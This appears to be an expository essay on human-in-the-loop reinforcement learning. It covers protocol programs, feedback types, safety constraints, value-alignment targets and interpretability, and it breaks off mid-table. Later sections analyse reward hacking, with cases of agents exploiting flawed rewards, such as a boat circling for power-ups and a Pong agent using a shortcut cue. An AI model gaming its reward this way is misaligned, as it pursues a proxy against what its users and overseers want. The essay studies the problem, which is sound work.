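# Why human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning is proposed as a route to value-aligned, interpretable and safe systems

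## Reinforcement learning and the people in its loop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program tries actions, receives a number that grades each outcome, and shifts towards the actions that earned high numbers. Engineers have used it to build game players, recommendation systems, robot controllers and chatbots. In the usual textbook account, someone fixes the grading rule before training starts and then steps back. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, people stay involved during training. They grade the program's behaviour, show it what to do, or stop it before it does damage. Many researchers propose this as a way to build systems that pursue what people value, that people can understand, and that cause no serious harm during or after training.

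### The household robot

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) opens with the example of a robot learning to do household chores. The robot's control program is the *agent*. At each step the agent observes a *state* (where the robot stands, what it is holding, which plates are still on the table) and picks an *action*, such as reaching for a plate. The world then moves to a new state, partly by chance, since a plate can slip. A *reward function* gives the agent a number for the earlier state and the action taken in it. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy.

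What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for every plate it puts away and −50 for every plate it breaks, and γ is 0.9. If it puts a plate away at the first step, waits at the second and breaks a plate at the third, its return is 10 + 0 + 0.81 × (−50), or −30.5. Because the world is partly random, the same policy can produce different returns from one run to the next, so the agent looks for the policy with the highest average return.

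A *Markov decision process* consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the reward function and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The chapter *Reinforcement Learning* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes an agent that at first knows only which states and actions are possible, not which states its actions will lead to or what will earn reward. It has to find out by trying, and when the agent is a robot working around plates and children, some attempts will go badly.

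This formalism includes no people and treats the reward function as given, but in practice people are involved. Abel and colleagues imagine engineers who move the robot between simulation, practice rooms and real houses, and who tweak its reward function and sensors over time. During real-world training, the engineers may step in to keep the robot from damaging itself, destroying valuable goods or hurting someone.

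### What counts as being in the loop

Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning is reinforcement learning in which people's input changes what the agent learns while it is still learning. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) define it similarly in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, where human input enters during the agent's learning process and allows repeated updates. *CueLearner* (2025), a paper on teaching robots by relative feedback, instead uses the term for agents that learn from a trainer and from a reward in the environment at the same time. In current robotics, the term often implies more physical involvement, as in *BEE* (2026), which describes a human operator who guides the policy as the robot acts.

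The purpose also varies, and is often more modest than the safety literature suggests. *BEE* credits the operator with making exploration more efficient. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes teachers who speed up or improve an agent's learning, for instance when rewards are rare or the agent is stuck. If human help halves the time a robot needs to learn to stack plates, that does not show that the robot shares its owner's values.

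An engineer who writes a reward function, starts the training run and goes home is outside the loop. Her judgement shapes everything the robot learns, but she never reacts to what it does "while it is still learning". She is practising reward design, and human involvement during learning is meant to make up for the shortcomings of that method.

An engineer who rewrites the reward after every run is harder to classify. If the robot keeps its policy between runs, her changes steer an agent that is still learning, so she is in its loop, though on a slow cycle. If she wipes the policy each time, no agent's reward changes while it is learning, so she is in the project's loop but not the agent's. Abel and colleagues do not make this distinction. They count adjusting the reward function over time as one way their engineers are in the loop. That is a natural view for engineers, but it makes it hard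 to say what a training run without human involvement would look like.

Suppose people compare a few thousand pairs of recorded robot movements in a single round. Engineers fit a *reward model*, a function that predicts people's judgements, to the answers, and the robot trains against that model without further human input. Most people in the field would call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and class it as a human-in-the-loop method. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (2025) classes RLHF this way, while noting that developers often collect the preferences offline. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) is stricter and concentrates on methods that gather feedback interactively and online. Its generic algorithm repeatedly asks people about the agent's behaviour,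 updates the reward model and trains the policy.

A single batch of judgements collected before training does not count as human-in-the-loop under the definition above, because the resulting reward model is as fixed during training as a hand-written rule, though it may well be a better rule. Good results from a single batch are therefore evidence for learning rewards from people's judgements, but not for keeping people involved as the agent learns. Writers who cite the success of chatbots in support of human-in-the-loop training can easily confuse the two. Feedback can also come too late. *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* criticises existing methods that collect feedback only after training, when it can no longer inform the learning, and instead alternates between asking users and generating new policies.

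In the last case, a person can switch off a robot that has finished training. She oversees the robot but doesn't teach it, because its policy no longer changes. She would be in the loop if the robot kept learning and treated each shutdown as evidence of what people dislike. Kaufmann and colleagues list emergency stops among the kinds of feedback that can supplement others in training a reward model.

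### A program between the agent and the world

Abel and colleagues wanted a description of such arrangements that did not depend on the agent's learning algorithm. Ordinarily, the agent receives a state and a reward and outputs an action. They place a *protocol program* between the agent and its environment. The program has the same inputs and output as the agent, so it can take the agent's place. It may query the agent, the person or both before it sends an action to the environment.

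This lets a person alter three things. She can change the states the agent sees, by hiding confusing details or by showing it a simulated house until she judges the robot ready for the real one. She can change the actions that reach the world, for example by keeping the robot's arm still when it tries to reach for a hot pan. She can also change the rewards the agent receives, by replacing the reward function's number or adding to it. Methods can use any one of these changes or any combination of them, which makes seven families.

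The paper illustrates blocked actions with a small grid containing lava pits, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and falling into lava gives −200. When the agent tries to step into a pit, the program sends no move to the environment, tells the agent it is still on the same square, and returns a reward of −200 or lower. The agent is then less likely to try the step again. It gets no sign that a person intervened, so its data are the same as if it had hit a wall and been penalized for it. Abel and colleagues also prove that a person with roughly accurate estimates of how good each action is can block bad actions this way without ever blocking the best one.

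Changing rewards seems to be the channel that matters most for values, but its effect depends heavily on the details. Some changes leave the objective exactly as it was. In *potential-based shaping*, an older technique that the scheme includes, a person assigns each state a potential φ, high for promising states and low for others. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of γφ(s′) − φ(s). After discounting, these extras cancel in pairs along any route, because the first step contributes +γφ(s₁), the second contributes −γφ(s₁), and so on. If the potential is zero where the task ends, only −φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the starting state alone. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

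A person can therefore give thousands of helpful hints like these without changing what the agent is ultimately trained to achieve. The hints speed up learning, but they cannot fix a reward function that ranks the wrong policy highest. To fix that, people have to supply the rewards themselves, or at least be free to contradict the existing ones. Abel and colleagues do allow for a person who observes each state and action and returns a number. But they ask the protocol designer to maximize discounted reward from the environment, which mostly assumes that the environment's reward is right.

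Because the scheme must work with any agent, it treats the agent as a black box. The person sees what the agent did but not why, and the agent cannot ask her an informative question. Abel and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and accept them for the sake of generality. In their experiments, a program did the blocking instead of a person, who would have had a huge amount of work and might have slowed training unacceptably. The experiments therefore show how well-chosen interventions help a learner, without testing how well people would choose them.

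### What people can tell an agent

The scheme says where a person's input enters. The input itself comes in several kinds:

- **Demonstration.** The person does the task, say by loading the dishwasher, and the agent learns from the recording.
- **Score.** The person marks one piece of the robot's behaviour as good or bad, or gives it a number.
- **Comparison.** The person watches two attempts and picks the better one.
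- **Correction.** The person improves on what the robot has just done, for instance by moving a badly placed cup.
- **Intervention.** The person blocks the robot's action during training, or takes over the controls.
- **Stated reason.** The person explains in words what was wrong: the glass stood too close to the edge.

Metz and colleagues describe an idea by Jeon and others that unifies several of these kinds of feedback by treating each as a choice from a set of options. A person who compares two attempts chooses one of them, and a person who demonstrates a task chooses one way of doing it from all the ways she might have done it. Either choice is evidence about the reward function she has in mind, and a learning algorithm can use that evidence to infer the function.

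The kinds of feedback require different things from people. A demonstration carries a lot of information, but only someone able to do the task can give one. Scoring doesn't require that ability, but it does require consistency, and a lone score has no fixed reference point, so one person's 7 on Monday may be her 5 on Thursday. Kaufmann and colleagues report that people generally find comparisons easier to give than ratings, but that each comparison provides little information. Interventions require someone to be there at the right moment, and engineers still have to decide how the system should interpret a takeover. *BEE* describes some methods that have the robot imitate the operator's corrections and others that treat the takeover as a sign that the robot was heading toward a low-value state.

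Household robots illustrate the case for varied input. Metz and colleagues imagine a robot that has trained in general environments and then arrives in a new home. It still has to learn where its owners keep things, which of its habits annoy them and how to use their tools. Engineers at the factory could not have known these things, and most owners would rather point at the right cupboard than write instructions.

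### Is all reinforcement learning already human-in-the-loop?

Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, thinks it is a mistake to treat human involvement as optional, as the definition so far does. The reward function "must come from somewhere", and at present it comes from a person. People also decide that the problem is worth solving, choose the states and actions, pick the algorithm and judge whether the result is fit for use. Taylor is responding to a well-known claim by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton that maximising reward is enough to produce most of the abilities that researchers study as intelligence. He accepts that this may be true, but objects that the framing draws attention away from whoever supplies the reward.

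Retzlaff and colleagues, including Taylor, develop this view by dividing a project into four phases. The project can return to an earlier phase at any time, and they argue that people need explanations of the agent in every phase.

| Phase | What people do | Is the agent learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Define the problem, the states and actions, and the reward function | Not yet |
| Learning | Score behaviour, advise on actions or forbid them, give demonstrations | Yes |
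| Evaluation | Probe the policy and its limits, decide whether it is ready | No, though a poor result can send it back to training |
| Deployment | Put the agent to real work, decide whether it should go on learning | Only if the developers choose |

This is hard to dispute as a description of how such systems come about, but it is too broad as a definition of "human-in-the-loop". If all reinforcement learning has a human in its loop, then the claim that human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning leads to safe and value-aligned systems is a claim about all reinforcement learning, and it is plainly false. Taylor himself mentions the boat that got stuck in a reward loop rather than complete its task. A person wrote that boat's reward function, so under the broad definition it was a human-in-the-loop system. A claim about the benefits of human involvement also needs a comparison with systems that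 lack it, and the broad definition leaves no such systems.

Taylor does not need the comparison, since he wants researchers to study the human side of every phase. His third phase covers the decisions people must make about training, such as whether to build a simulator. He puts the narrower idea, the help people may give the agent as it learns, in a separate phase 3′. The argument about safety and values is almost entirely about this help. Phase 3′ is also the only phase for which he lists all five of his groups of people, from business staff and subject experts to laypeople.

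The broad view does improve that argument in one respect, by ruling out a simplistic contrast between machines that learn alone and machines that learn from people. Human judgement, including its errors, goes into the reward function either way. Advocates of human involvement during learning therefore have to show that an hour of a person's attention does more good while the agent learns than it would if spent on the reward function beforehand or on testing afterwards.

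Keeping a person in the loop may help because she has to judge only the states that the agent reaches, including ones she would never have thought of, whereas a reward function written in advance has to give a sensible number for every state the agent could ever reach. Abel and colleagues note that a person who blocks an agent's actions can wait to see what comes up, even if she knows little about the environment or how the agent learns. Kaufmann and colleagues make a similar point about rewards, which people can adjust as the agent's behaviour changes and takes it into unfamiliar situations. But a robot may act many times a second for weeks, and Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, complain of a "human bottleneck" because the need for constant vigilance limits how long and how widely anyone can train.

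### The argument in steps

With the narrow meaning in hand, the case for human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning runs as follows.

1. A system that acts among people is useful only if it is safe, value-aligned and interpretable: it does no serious harm, it pursues what the people concerned want, and they can understand why it acts as it does.
2. Reward design alone does not secure these properties.
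3. People hold the information that is missing from a reward function written in advance.
4. People can pass that information to the agent while it is learning.
5. Therefore people should guide agents while they learn.

The conclusion does not follow from the four premises as they stand. People can pass information on, but they may not pass on the right information, and collecting enough of it may be impractical. Someone who has the missing information might also do better to write it into a new reward function.

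Premise 3 also fits the three properties unequally well. It fits value alignment best, since the owners know where they want their cups. For safety, it holds as far as people can foresee danger. For interpretability, it seems to be backwards, because the person is the one who doesn't know why the agent acts as it does. Evans (2017), in *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, a talk on the project behind the protocol programs, gives the goal as policies that match human preferences, reached by safe learning, and does not mention interpretability. Xiao et al. (2025) include explainable reinforcement learning as one of five categories in their review of how people and learning agents interact. But explanation requires information to flow from the agent to the person, and *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (2023)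 observes that approaches with a human in the learning loop make no use of feedback from the robot to its teacher.

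## What safe, value-aligned and interpretable mean

The first premise of the argument is that a system acting among people is useful only if it is safe, value-aligned and interpretable. Researchers use all three words loosely, and some define one in terms of another. "Safe" is the least precise, because in reinforcement learning it can cover almost everything people want from a machine.

### Safety

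Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found four meanings of "safe" in the literature. Some researchers call an agent safe if it performs consistently in varied conditions, others if it keeps within set limits, others if its objective matches the true purpose of the task, and others if people can interrupt it. The paper's own definition combines these ideas. That is too broad to help test the argument, though a firm that builds household robots could reasonably want all four. If safety includes having the right objective, the premise counts value alignment twice. If it includes a way for people to intervene, human involvement contributes to safety by definition. A simpler and more useful definition is that a safe agent does no serious harm.

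A reinforcement learning agent can cause harm during training, through the policies it tries along the way, as well as after deployment, through the policy it ends up with. *Trial without Error* (2017) attributes the harm during training to the agent not yet having learned which actions to avoid. The problem is worst for a robot that learns by pure trial and error, without a model of its surroundings. According to *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, such a robot cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one.

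The usual formal treatment adds a cost function to the Markov decision process. At each step it gives a number c for the harm done, just as the reward function gives a number r for success, and engineers set a limit ε on the total. The agent's task is then:

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]
subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ ε

E stands for the average over many runs. If cost were part of the reward, so that a broken plate lost the robot 50 points and a stacked plate earned it 10, the robot could make up for each breakage by stacking five more plates. With a separate constraint on cost, stacking more plates cannot make up for breakages beyond the limit.

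A limit on average cost can still permit rare but serious harm. Suppose a broken plate has a cost of 1, a serious injury has a cost of 500, and the limit is 0.5 per run, leaving discounting aside. A robot that breaks one plate in every two runs meets the limit, and so does a robot that never breaks anything but seriously injures someone once in a thousand runs. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe stricter constraints that would distinguish between the two. A *probabilistic* constraint limits the chance that the total cost exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is 10 and the permitted chance is one in ten thousand, the robot that breaks plates meets the constraint and the one that injures people violates it. An *instantaneous* constraint applies at every step, so a limit of 1 per step rules out any serious injury.

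All of these versions need someone to define harm. That is easy when a formula exists, such as a maximum force for the robot's gripper. But no formula defines when a robot is too close to a toddler who has just learned to walk, and in such cases engineers need a learned function to judge whether the robot is breaking the rule. The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) adds in a footnote to *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that constrained optimisation requires designers to specify the constraints fully in advance, and that agents tend to respect them only approximately.

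The formula also doesn't specify which policies must satisfy it. During training, a robot uses a series of policies, π₁, π₂, ..., π_K, and the firm ships the last one. For the robot to be safe after deployment, only π_K must keep its expected cost under ε, but for it to be safe during training, every policy must do so, including π₁, which the robot uses before it has learned anything.

This distinction assumes that learning stops. It does in most deployed systems, but *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in real-world use, argues that learning should continue because the world keeps changing after deployment. A household robot that goes on learning in its owners' kitchen never reaches a final policy, and the owners bear the consequences of its experiments.

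### Value alignment

A value-aligned agent pursues what the people concerned want or value, rather than a faulty stand-in for it. Wanting and valuing are different, and Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets: instructions (such as an owner telling a household robot to clear the table), expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values.

A robot told to clear a table might follow the *instruction* literally and sweep everything onto the floor. To follow the owner's *intention*, it would have to carry the dishes to the kitchen and leave the half-finished jigsaw alone. That takes a lot of background knowledge about how people live and talk, and Gabriel thinks researchers are right to put substantial effort into closing the gap between instructions and intentions. But people's intentions can be misinformed or harmful. For example, an owner may sincerely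 intend the robot to mix two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas.

The robot could instead watch what the owner does and infer his *revealed preferences*. Gabriel thinks this is difficult in practice because many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. If the owner leaves cups in the sink, he may like them there, hate washing up, or forget. Watching him on ordinary evenings also teaches the robot very little about what he would want in a fire. Gabriel sees a moral difficulty too, because people often prefer things that harm them, or want to control or hurt others. He also cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have had few opportunities learn to want less, so a machine that serves their preferences would help to keep them deprived.

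*Informed preferences* are what the owner would want if he were rational and had all the facts. They leave out the cleaning products, but nobody can observe them directly, and a rational, well-informed person may still want to hurt someone. *Interests* are what is objectively good for him, such as health, company and some control over his own life. People broadly agree on the core of this list, but something can be in his interest without his having a right to it. For example, a robot might serve his interests by stealing the neighbours' parcels. With *values* as the target, the agent does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that. Gabriel favours this target partly because it can include the others. The robot could follow its owner's wishes within limits that protect everyone else, though someone would still have to decide whose values set the limits.

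*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises Gabriel's account of values as too vague to put into practice. It proposes instead that values are the criteria people use in choosing, except those that are merely means to something else. Researchers can ask people about these criteria. For example, a robot that sees a woman keep a chipped cup can record that preference, but if she explains that her daughter made the cup, the robot can apply that reason to her daughter's drawings on the fridge too.

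The choice of target matters for human-in-the-loop learning because each method of collecting human input tends to capture a particular target. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that inferring a reward function from people's behaviour aims at revealed preferences, while methods that try to correct for cognitive biases come closer to informed preferences. By the same reasoning, an agent trained on someone's choices between pairs of attempts learns which ones she preferred when asked, and it takes a further argument to show that it has learned her values. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since people click on links that neither benefit them nor reflect what they care about. The gap between preferences and values matters far more when a robot looks after a man who would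 rather skip his medicine than when it learns which cupboard the plates go in.

### Interpretability

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand why an agent acts as it does and predict what it will do. *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System* (2026) cites a similar definition, in which explanations must be understandable and let people predict the model's behaviour. Researchers can test whether people can make such predictions by showing them the agent's rules, or an explanation of them, then describing a new situation and asking what the agent will do.

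One way to pass the test is to give the agent a policy that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree with rules like "if a glass is near the edge, move it inwards". *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents with several objectives, calls this *intrinsic* explainability. In *post-hoc* explanation, engineers instead train an opaque policy, usually a neural network, and use a separate method to explain its behaviour. Many writers, including Retzlaff and colleagues, reserve "interpretability" for understanding how a system turns inputs into outputs and use "explainability" more broadly, though they admit the literature is inconsistent.

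A policy written as rules can still be hard to understand. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, note that decision trees built to imitate neural networks often grow too large for anyone to follow. The rules must also refer to things that people recognise, such as a glass rather than the brightness of pixel 4,071. One existing measure of interpretability, *simulatability*, is the time a person needs to work out the model's output for herself. Kohler and colleagues think the field's biggest challenge is its lack of definitions and of a common paradigm.

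A post-hoc explanation can be easy to follow but wrong. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the term *fidelity* for how faithfully an explanation represents the model. Low fidelity is dangerous because a clear explanation tends to reassure people whether or not it is true. Retzlaff and colleagues warn that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a decision, can create false trust. Owners who read a robot's explanations may trust it more without understanding it better, and understanding a badly trained robot ought to make them trust it less. Their increased trust is evidence of interpretability only if they also get better at predicting what the robot does.

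### Four household robots

With these definitions, it is easy to describe robots that have some of the properties and lack others.

| Robot | Safe during training | Safe after deployment | Value-aligned | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Learns the right goal but breaks things on the way | No | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Follows readable rules towards the wrong goal | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | Yes |
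| Passes every test, but nobody can understand it | Perhaps | Apparently | Apparently | No |

The motionless robot stays under any cost limit, and its behaviour is easy to predict. It is also useless, which is why the constrained formulation maximises return within a limit instead of minimising cost. Even its safety depends on the situation, because doing nothing may be harmful if a pan catches fire.

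The learner now handles the crockery exactly as its owners wish, but it broke forty plates and scalded the cat during training. An inspector who saw only the finished policy would find nothing wrong.

The robot with readable rules puts every object on the table into a cupboard, including dirty plates and the dinner someone is still eating. Its owners can see exactly what is wrong, but someone still has to change the rules or retrain it.

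The opaque robot is the hardest to judge because testers can't tell whether it has the goal its owners want. It may have behaved as if it did in every situation they tried, but for reasons that won't hold in some other situation.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a real example in *Pong*, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball to each other. The game's program makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball, so an agent can place its own paddle by watching the opponent's and largely ignoring the ball. Standard neural-network agents scored highly, and maps of the important parts of the screen suggested sensible reasons for their moves. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, the agents could no longer even catch the ball.

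The same researchers also built agents whose decisions people can inspect in stages. Each agent first lists the objects on the screen, then computes relations between them, such as distance and speed, and finally uses a decision tree to choose a move. The inspectable agent relied on the opponent's paddle, as the opaque one had, but its readable stages let the researchers find the fault and see what to remove. They corrected it by removing the vertical distance between the two paddles from the agent's inputs.

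### Does a useful system need all three?

Retzlaff and colleagues argue that safety and responsibility are essential where failures can directly harm people, and that explanations help to secure both and to win acceptance in fields such as medicine, finance and defence. They give the example of forestry robots: researchers have tested these thoroughly in simulation, but few work in real forests because of problems with robustness and security.

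This scarcity suggests that safety matters, but it is only weak evidence that interpretability does. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, attributes the limits of reinforcement learning's success to brittle algorithms, their need for large amounts of data and their reliance on accurate simulators. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) names two central obstacles: a shortage of exploration data and changes in the deployment environment that may force a redesign. It lists interpretability only as one of several research priorities. Making an agent's policy readable does not solve the shortage of data if a hospital cannot let the agent experiment on patients.

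The premise also has apparent counterexamples. Game-playing agents are useful to researchers and players who have no idea why they choose a given move, but the premise covers only systems that act among people, and a chess program can do little harm. Recommenders are a stronger counterexample. Retzlaff and colleagues cite those at Netflix and Spotify as successful uses of reinforcement learning. They affect what very large numbers of people watch and hear, and a viewer can enjoy a good suggestion without knowing why it appeared. They may not be well aligned either, since *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* connects the pursuit of user "engagement" with the spread of misinformation. A recommender can be useful to its owner, and usually to its users, while falling short on interpretability and alignment, so the premise is false as it stands. Kohler and colleagues themselves treat it as an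 open question whether anyone should develop interpretable agents outside fields where transparency is imperative.

One defence of interpretability is that it helps people check the other two properties. The *Pong* result supports this, since the agent had a serious fault despite its high scores and plausible-looking maps. But hiding the opponent was an ordinary behavioural test, and any tester who had thought of it would have caught the fault without looking inside the agent. The readable version gives testers a hint about which test to run. In *Pong*, a tester could manage without the hint by hiding each of the three moving objects in turn. Nobody can do that with everything in a house, so a readable policy would save far more work there.

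It would also be much harder to produce. Delfosse and colleagues gave their agents ready-made descriptions of the objects on the screen, and no such list exists for a kitchen. *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System* asserts a fundamental trade-off between a model's performance and the quality of its explanations. That seems too strong as a general rule, because the readable agents did about as well as standard ones, or better, across nine Atari games. Whether the trade-off holds for robots in homes is unknown.

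It is easier to defend the more modest premise that, where mistakes are serious, a system that acts among people should be safe and value-aligned, and people need a reliable way to check that it is. A readable policy is one way, and extensive testing or a long supervised trial might sometimes work instead. Human involvement in training could then be worthwhile even if it didn't make the system more interpretable, as long as people could check the result by other means.

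### Three stages for robots

A robot that works beside people needs several of these properties at once, and the order in which it acquires them matters. In *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues propose three stages. The first is *safe exploration*, in which the robot learns about a new environment without harming itself, its surroundings or anyone nearby. They compare the human's role to that of parents watching an infant who puts harmful things in its mouth.

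The second stage is *safety value alignment*, in which the robot learns what people count as acceptable behaviour. A sensor can register a collision, but other cases need a human judge. The paper's example is whether a self-driving car should cut into a queue to reach its destination sooner, which could be wrong even if it injures nobody. The paper writes of both aligning robots with users' intentions and abiding by moral values, which are different targets in Gabriel's terms. The last stage is *safe collaboration*, in which robot and person work towards a shared goal, such as assembling a product or handing over a tool.

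The order makes sense for an engineer planning a project, but the stages can't be entirely separate. To explore a living room safely, a robot must already know something about what its owners would mind losing, which it is supposed to learn in the second stage. Gu and colleagues partly address this by having people intervene from the beginning. They recognise that this would take too much labour to be practical in complex settings, and suggest that two-way communication could reduce it, with the robot asking questions and explaining its behaviour, and people questioning the robot. Their article sets out a research programme and does not test the framework experimentally.

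Interpretability, here called transparency, is one of four open challenges rather than one of the stages. Proposals for achieving it include a robot that makes hesitant gestures when it is uncertain. But the plan for saving human labour relies on the robot's explanations from the first stage onwards, so this challenge must be at least partly solved before the robot starts to explore.

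## Why a reward function written in advance may not be enough

The case for keeping people in the loop depends on reward design alone being insufficient to produce safe, value-aligned and interpretable agents. This is easy to accept for interpretability, because a reward function only scores behaviour, and even a perfect one does not make the inner workings of the trained policy easier to understand. The claims about safety and value alignment need evidence.

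Critics of reward design point to three faults. The reward function may omit something people care about. It may let the agent get a high return through behaviour the designer did not want. Or it may describe the task correctly but give reward so rarely that the agent cannot learn from it. Writers often fail to distinguish these faults, partly because engineers who try to fix the third tend to cause one of the others.

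### The forgotten kitchen

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, imagine a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the engineer forgets the kitchen and rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom, at 1 each. The robot gains nothing by cleaning the kitchen, so the owner may well come home to a dirty one. But the robot can't exploit the omission, because whenever one choice of rooms gets more reward than another, it is at least as good for the owner.

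If the engineer forgets the bedroom too, the robot gets a reward of 1 for cleaning only the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms. The owner would rather have two clean rooms than one, so the robot now gets a higher reward for a worse result.

Ignoring fine distinctions has similarly uneven effects. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, an engineer can safely give each a reward of 1. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, she can't, because the attic and bedroom together would earn 2 and the kitchen only 1, even though the owner values the kitchen at 3 and the other two rooms at 2.5 combined. To know whether her simplification is safe, the engineer needs the values she was trying to do without.

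In a bigger world, an omission from the reward can do more damage than leaving one room dirty. Skalse and colleagues cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that optimising a reward based on only some of the features that matter can make the outcome arbitrarily bad by the true standard. This holds under the assumptions that each further improvement in a feature is worth less than the last and requires a larger sacrifice of the others. A robot rewarded only for spotless floors would fit these assumptions, because the last speck of dirt hardly matters, but the robot may spend hours and a lot of bleach removing it while the rest of the house goes to ruin.

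### A definition of reward hacking

Call the reward that engineers write the *proxy*, and the reward that would capture what people want the *true reward*. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under reward function R₁, and J₂(π) its average return under R₂. Skalse and colleagues define R₁ and R₂ as *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

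J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ therefore raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy return never lowers the true return.

Two kinds of unhackable pair are uninteresting. In the first, one of the rewards gives every policy the same return, so the agent can learn nothing from it. In the second, the two rewards give the same ranking of policies, so the proxy is as good as the true reward. The paper's main theorem is that these are the only unhackable pairs if the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random. Under that condition, no imperfect but informative proxy is safe to optimise without limit.

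In the three-room house, the harmless reward that covered the attic and bedroom becomes hackable once robots can act randomly. A robot that cleans only the attic, on a random half of days, earns 0.5 on average and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns less reward, 0, but is worth more to the owner, 1.

The general proof relies on a policy's average return being a weighted sum. Each state and action contributes its reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. Each policy can therefore be treated as a point whose coordinates are its discounted visit counts, and each reward function has one fixed direction in which return rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Policies that randomise fill the space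 without gaps, so the step always leads to another policy.

It doesn't help to consider only policies that score close to the maximum under the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, because these sets still have room for the small step. Limiting the choice to a finite list of policies does help. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and almost any such list, some informative, imperfect and unhackable proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original proof used without stating, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. Knowing that such a proxy exists does not help an engineer find it.

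The same 2026 paper extends the reasoning to simulators, where training can produce the wrong policy even if the reward is exactly right. Suppose a robot practises in a simulated house where plates are slightly less slippery than real ones. A policy that grabs plates quickly might score higher than a careful one in simulation but lower in a real kitchen. The paper proves that on large sets of policies, such reversals are essentially unavoidable unless the simulator ranks all the policies correctly. Limiting the choice to a finite list of policies no longer guarantees that reversals can be avoided.

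A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, but training may never make that change. The definition also counts harmless cases. A policy that scores badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward makes the pair of rewards hackable, even if training is very unlikely to produce that policy. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and say that in practice, as of 2022, people had usually been able to avoid reward hacking with some care.

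*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also calls the definition particularly strict, and proves a much narrower guarantee. It compares only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under a corrected reward, and gives conditions under which the corrected reward and the true reward do not rank them in opposite orders. This is enough for an engineer who only wants to know whether the new robot is worse than the old one.

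Experiments suggest that reward hacking is a real danger, though it doesn't occur in every setting. Skalse and colleagues report that Pan and others wrote flawed rewards for nine settings and found that agents hacked them in five. In some experiments, the true return at first rose with the proxy reward, then suddenly collapsed as the proxy kept rising, so an engineer who checked early in training would not have seen the problem.

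The theorem applies to any fixed reward, and Skalse and colleagues expect rewards learned from people to be hackable too, so it does not justify replacing written rewards with learned ones. They recommend restricting the policies an agent can use, limiting how hard it optimises, or using methods that do not optimise a reward. People watching an agent train could help with the first two by blocking some actions or stopping the run, though a program could also do either.

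### A boat that goes in circles

The best-known case of reward hacking is a boat-racing agent that Clark and Amodei described in 2016. The boat went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. A simplified race with invented numbers shows how a sensible-looking reward can produce this behaviour.

Suppose the course takes 20 steps and crossing the finishing line pays 20. Beside the start is a loop where a bonus of 1 comes back every 4 steps for ever. With a discount factor of γ, the two plans are worth:

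finishing = 20γ²⁰
circling = γ⁴ + γ⁸ + γ¹² + … = γ⁴ / (1 − γ⁴)

| Discount factor | Finishing | Circling | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
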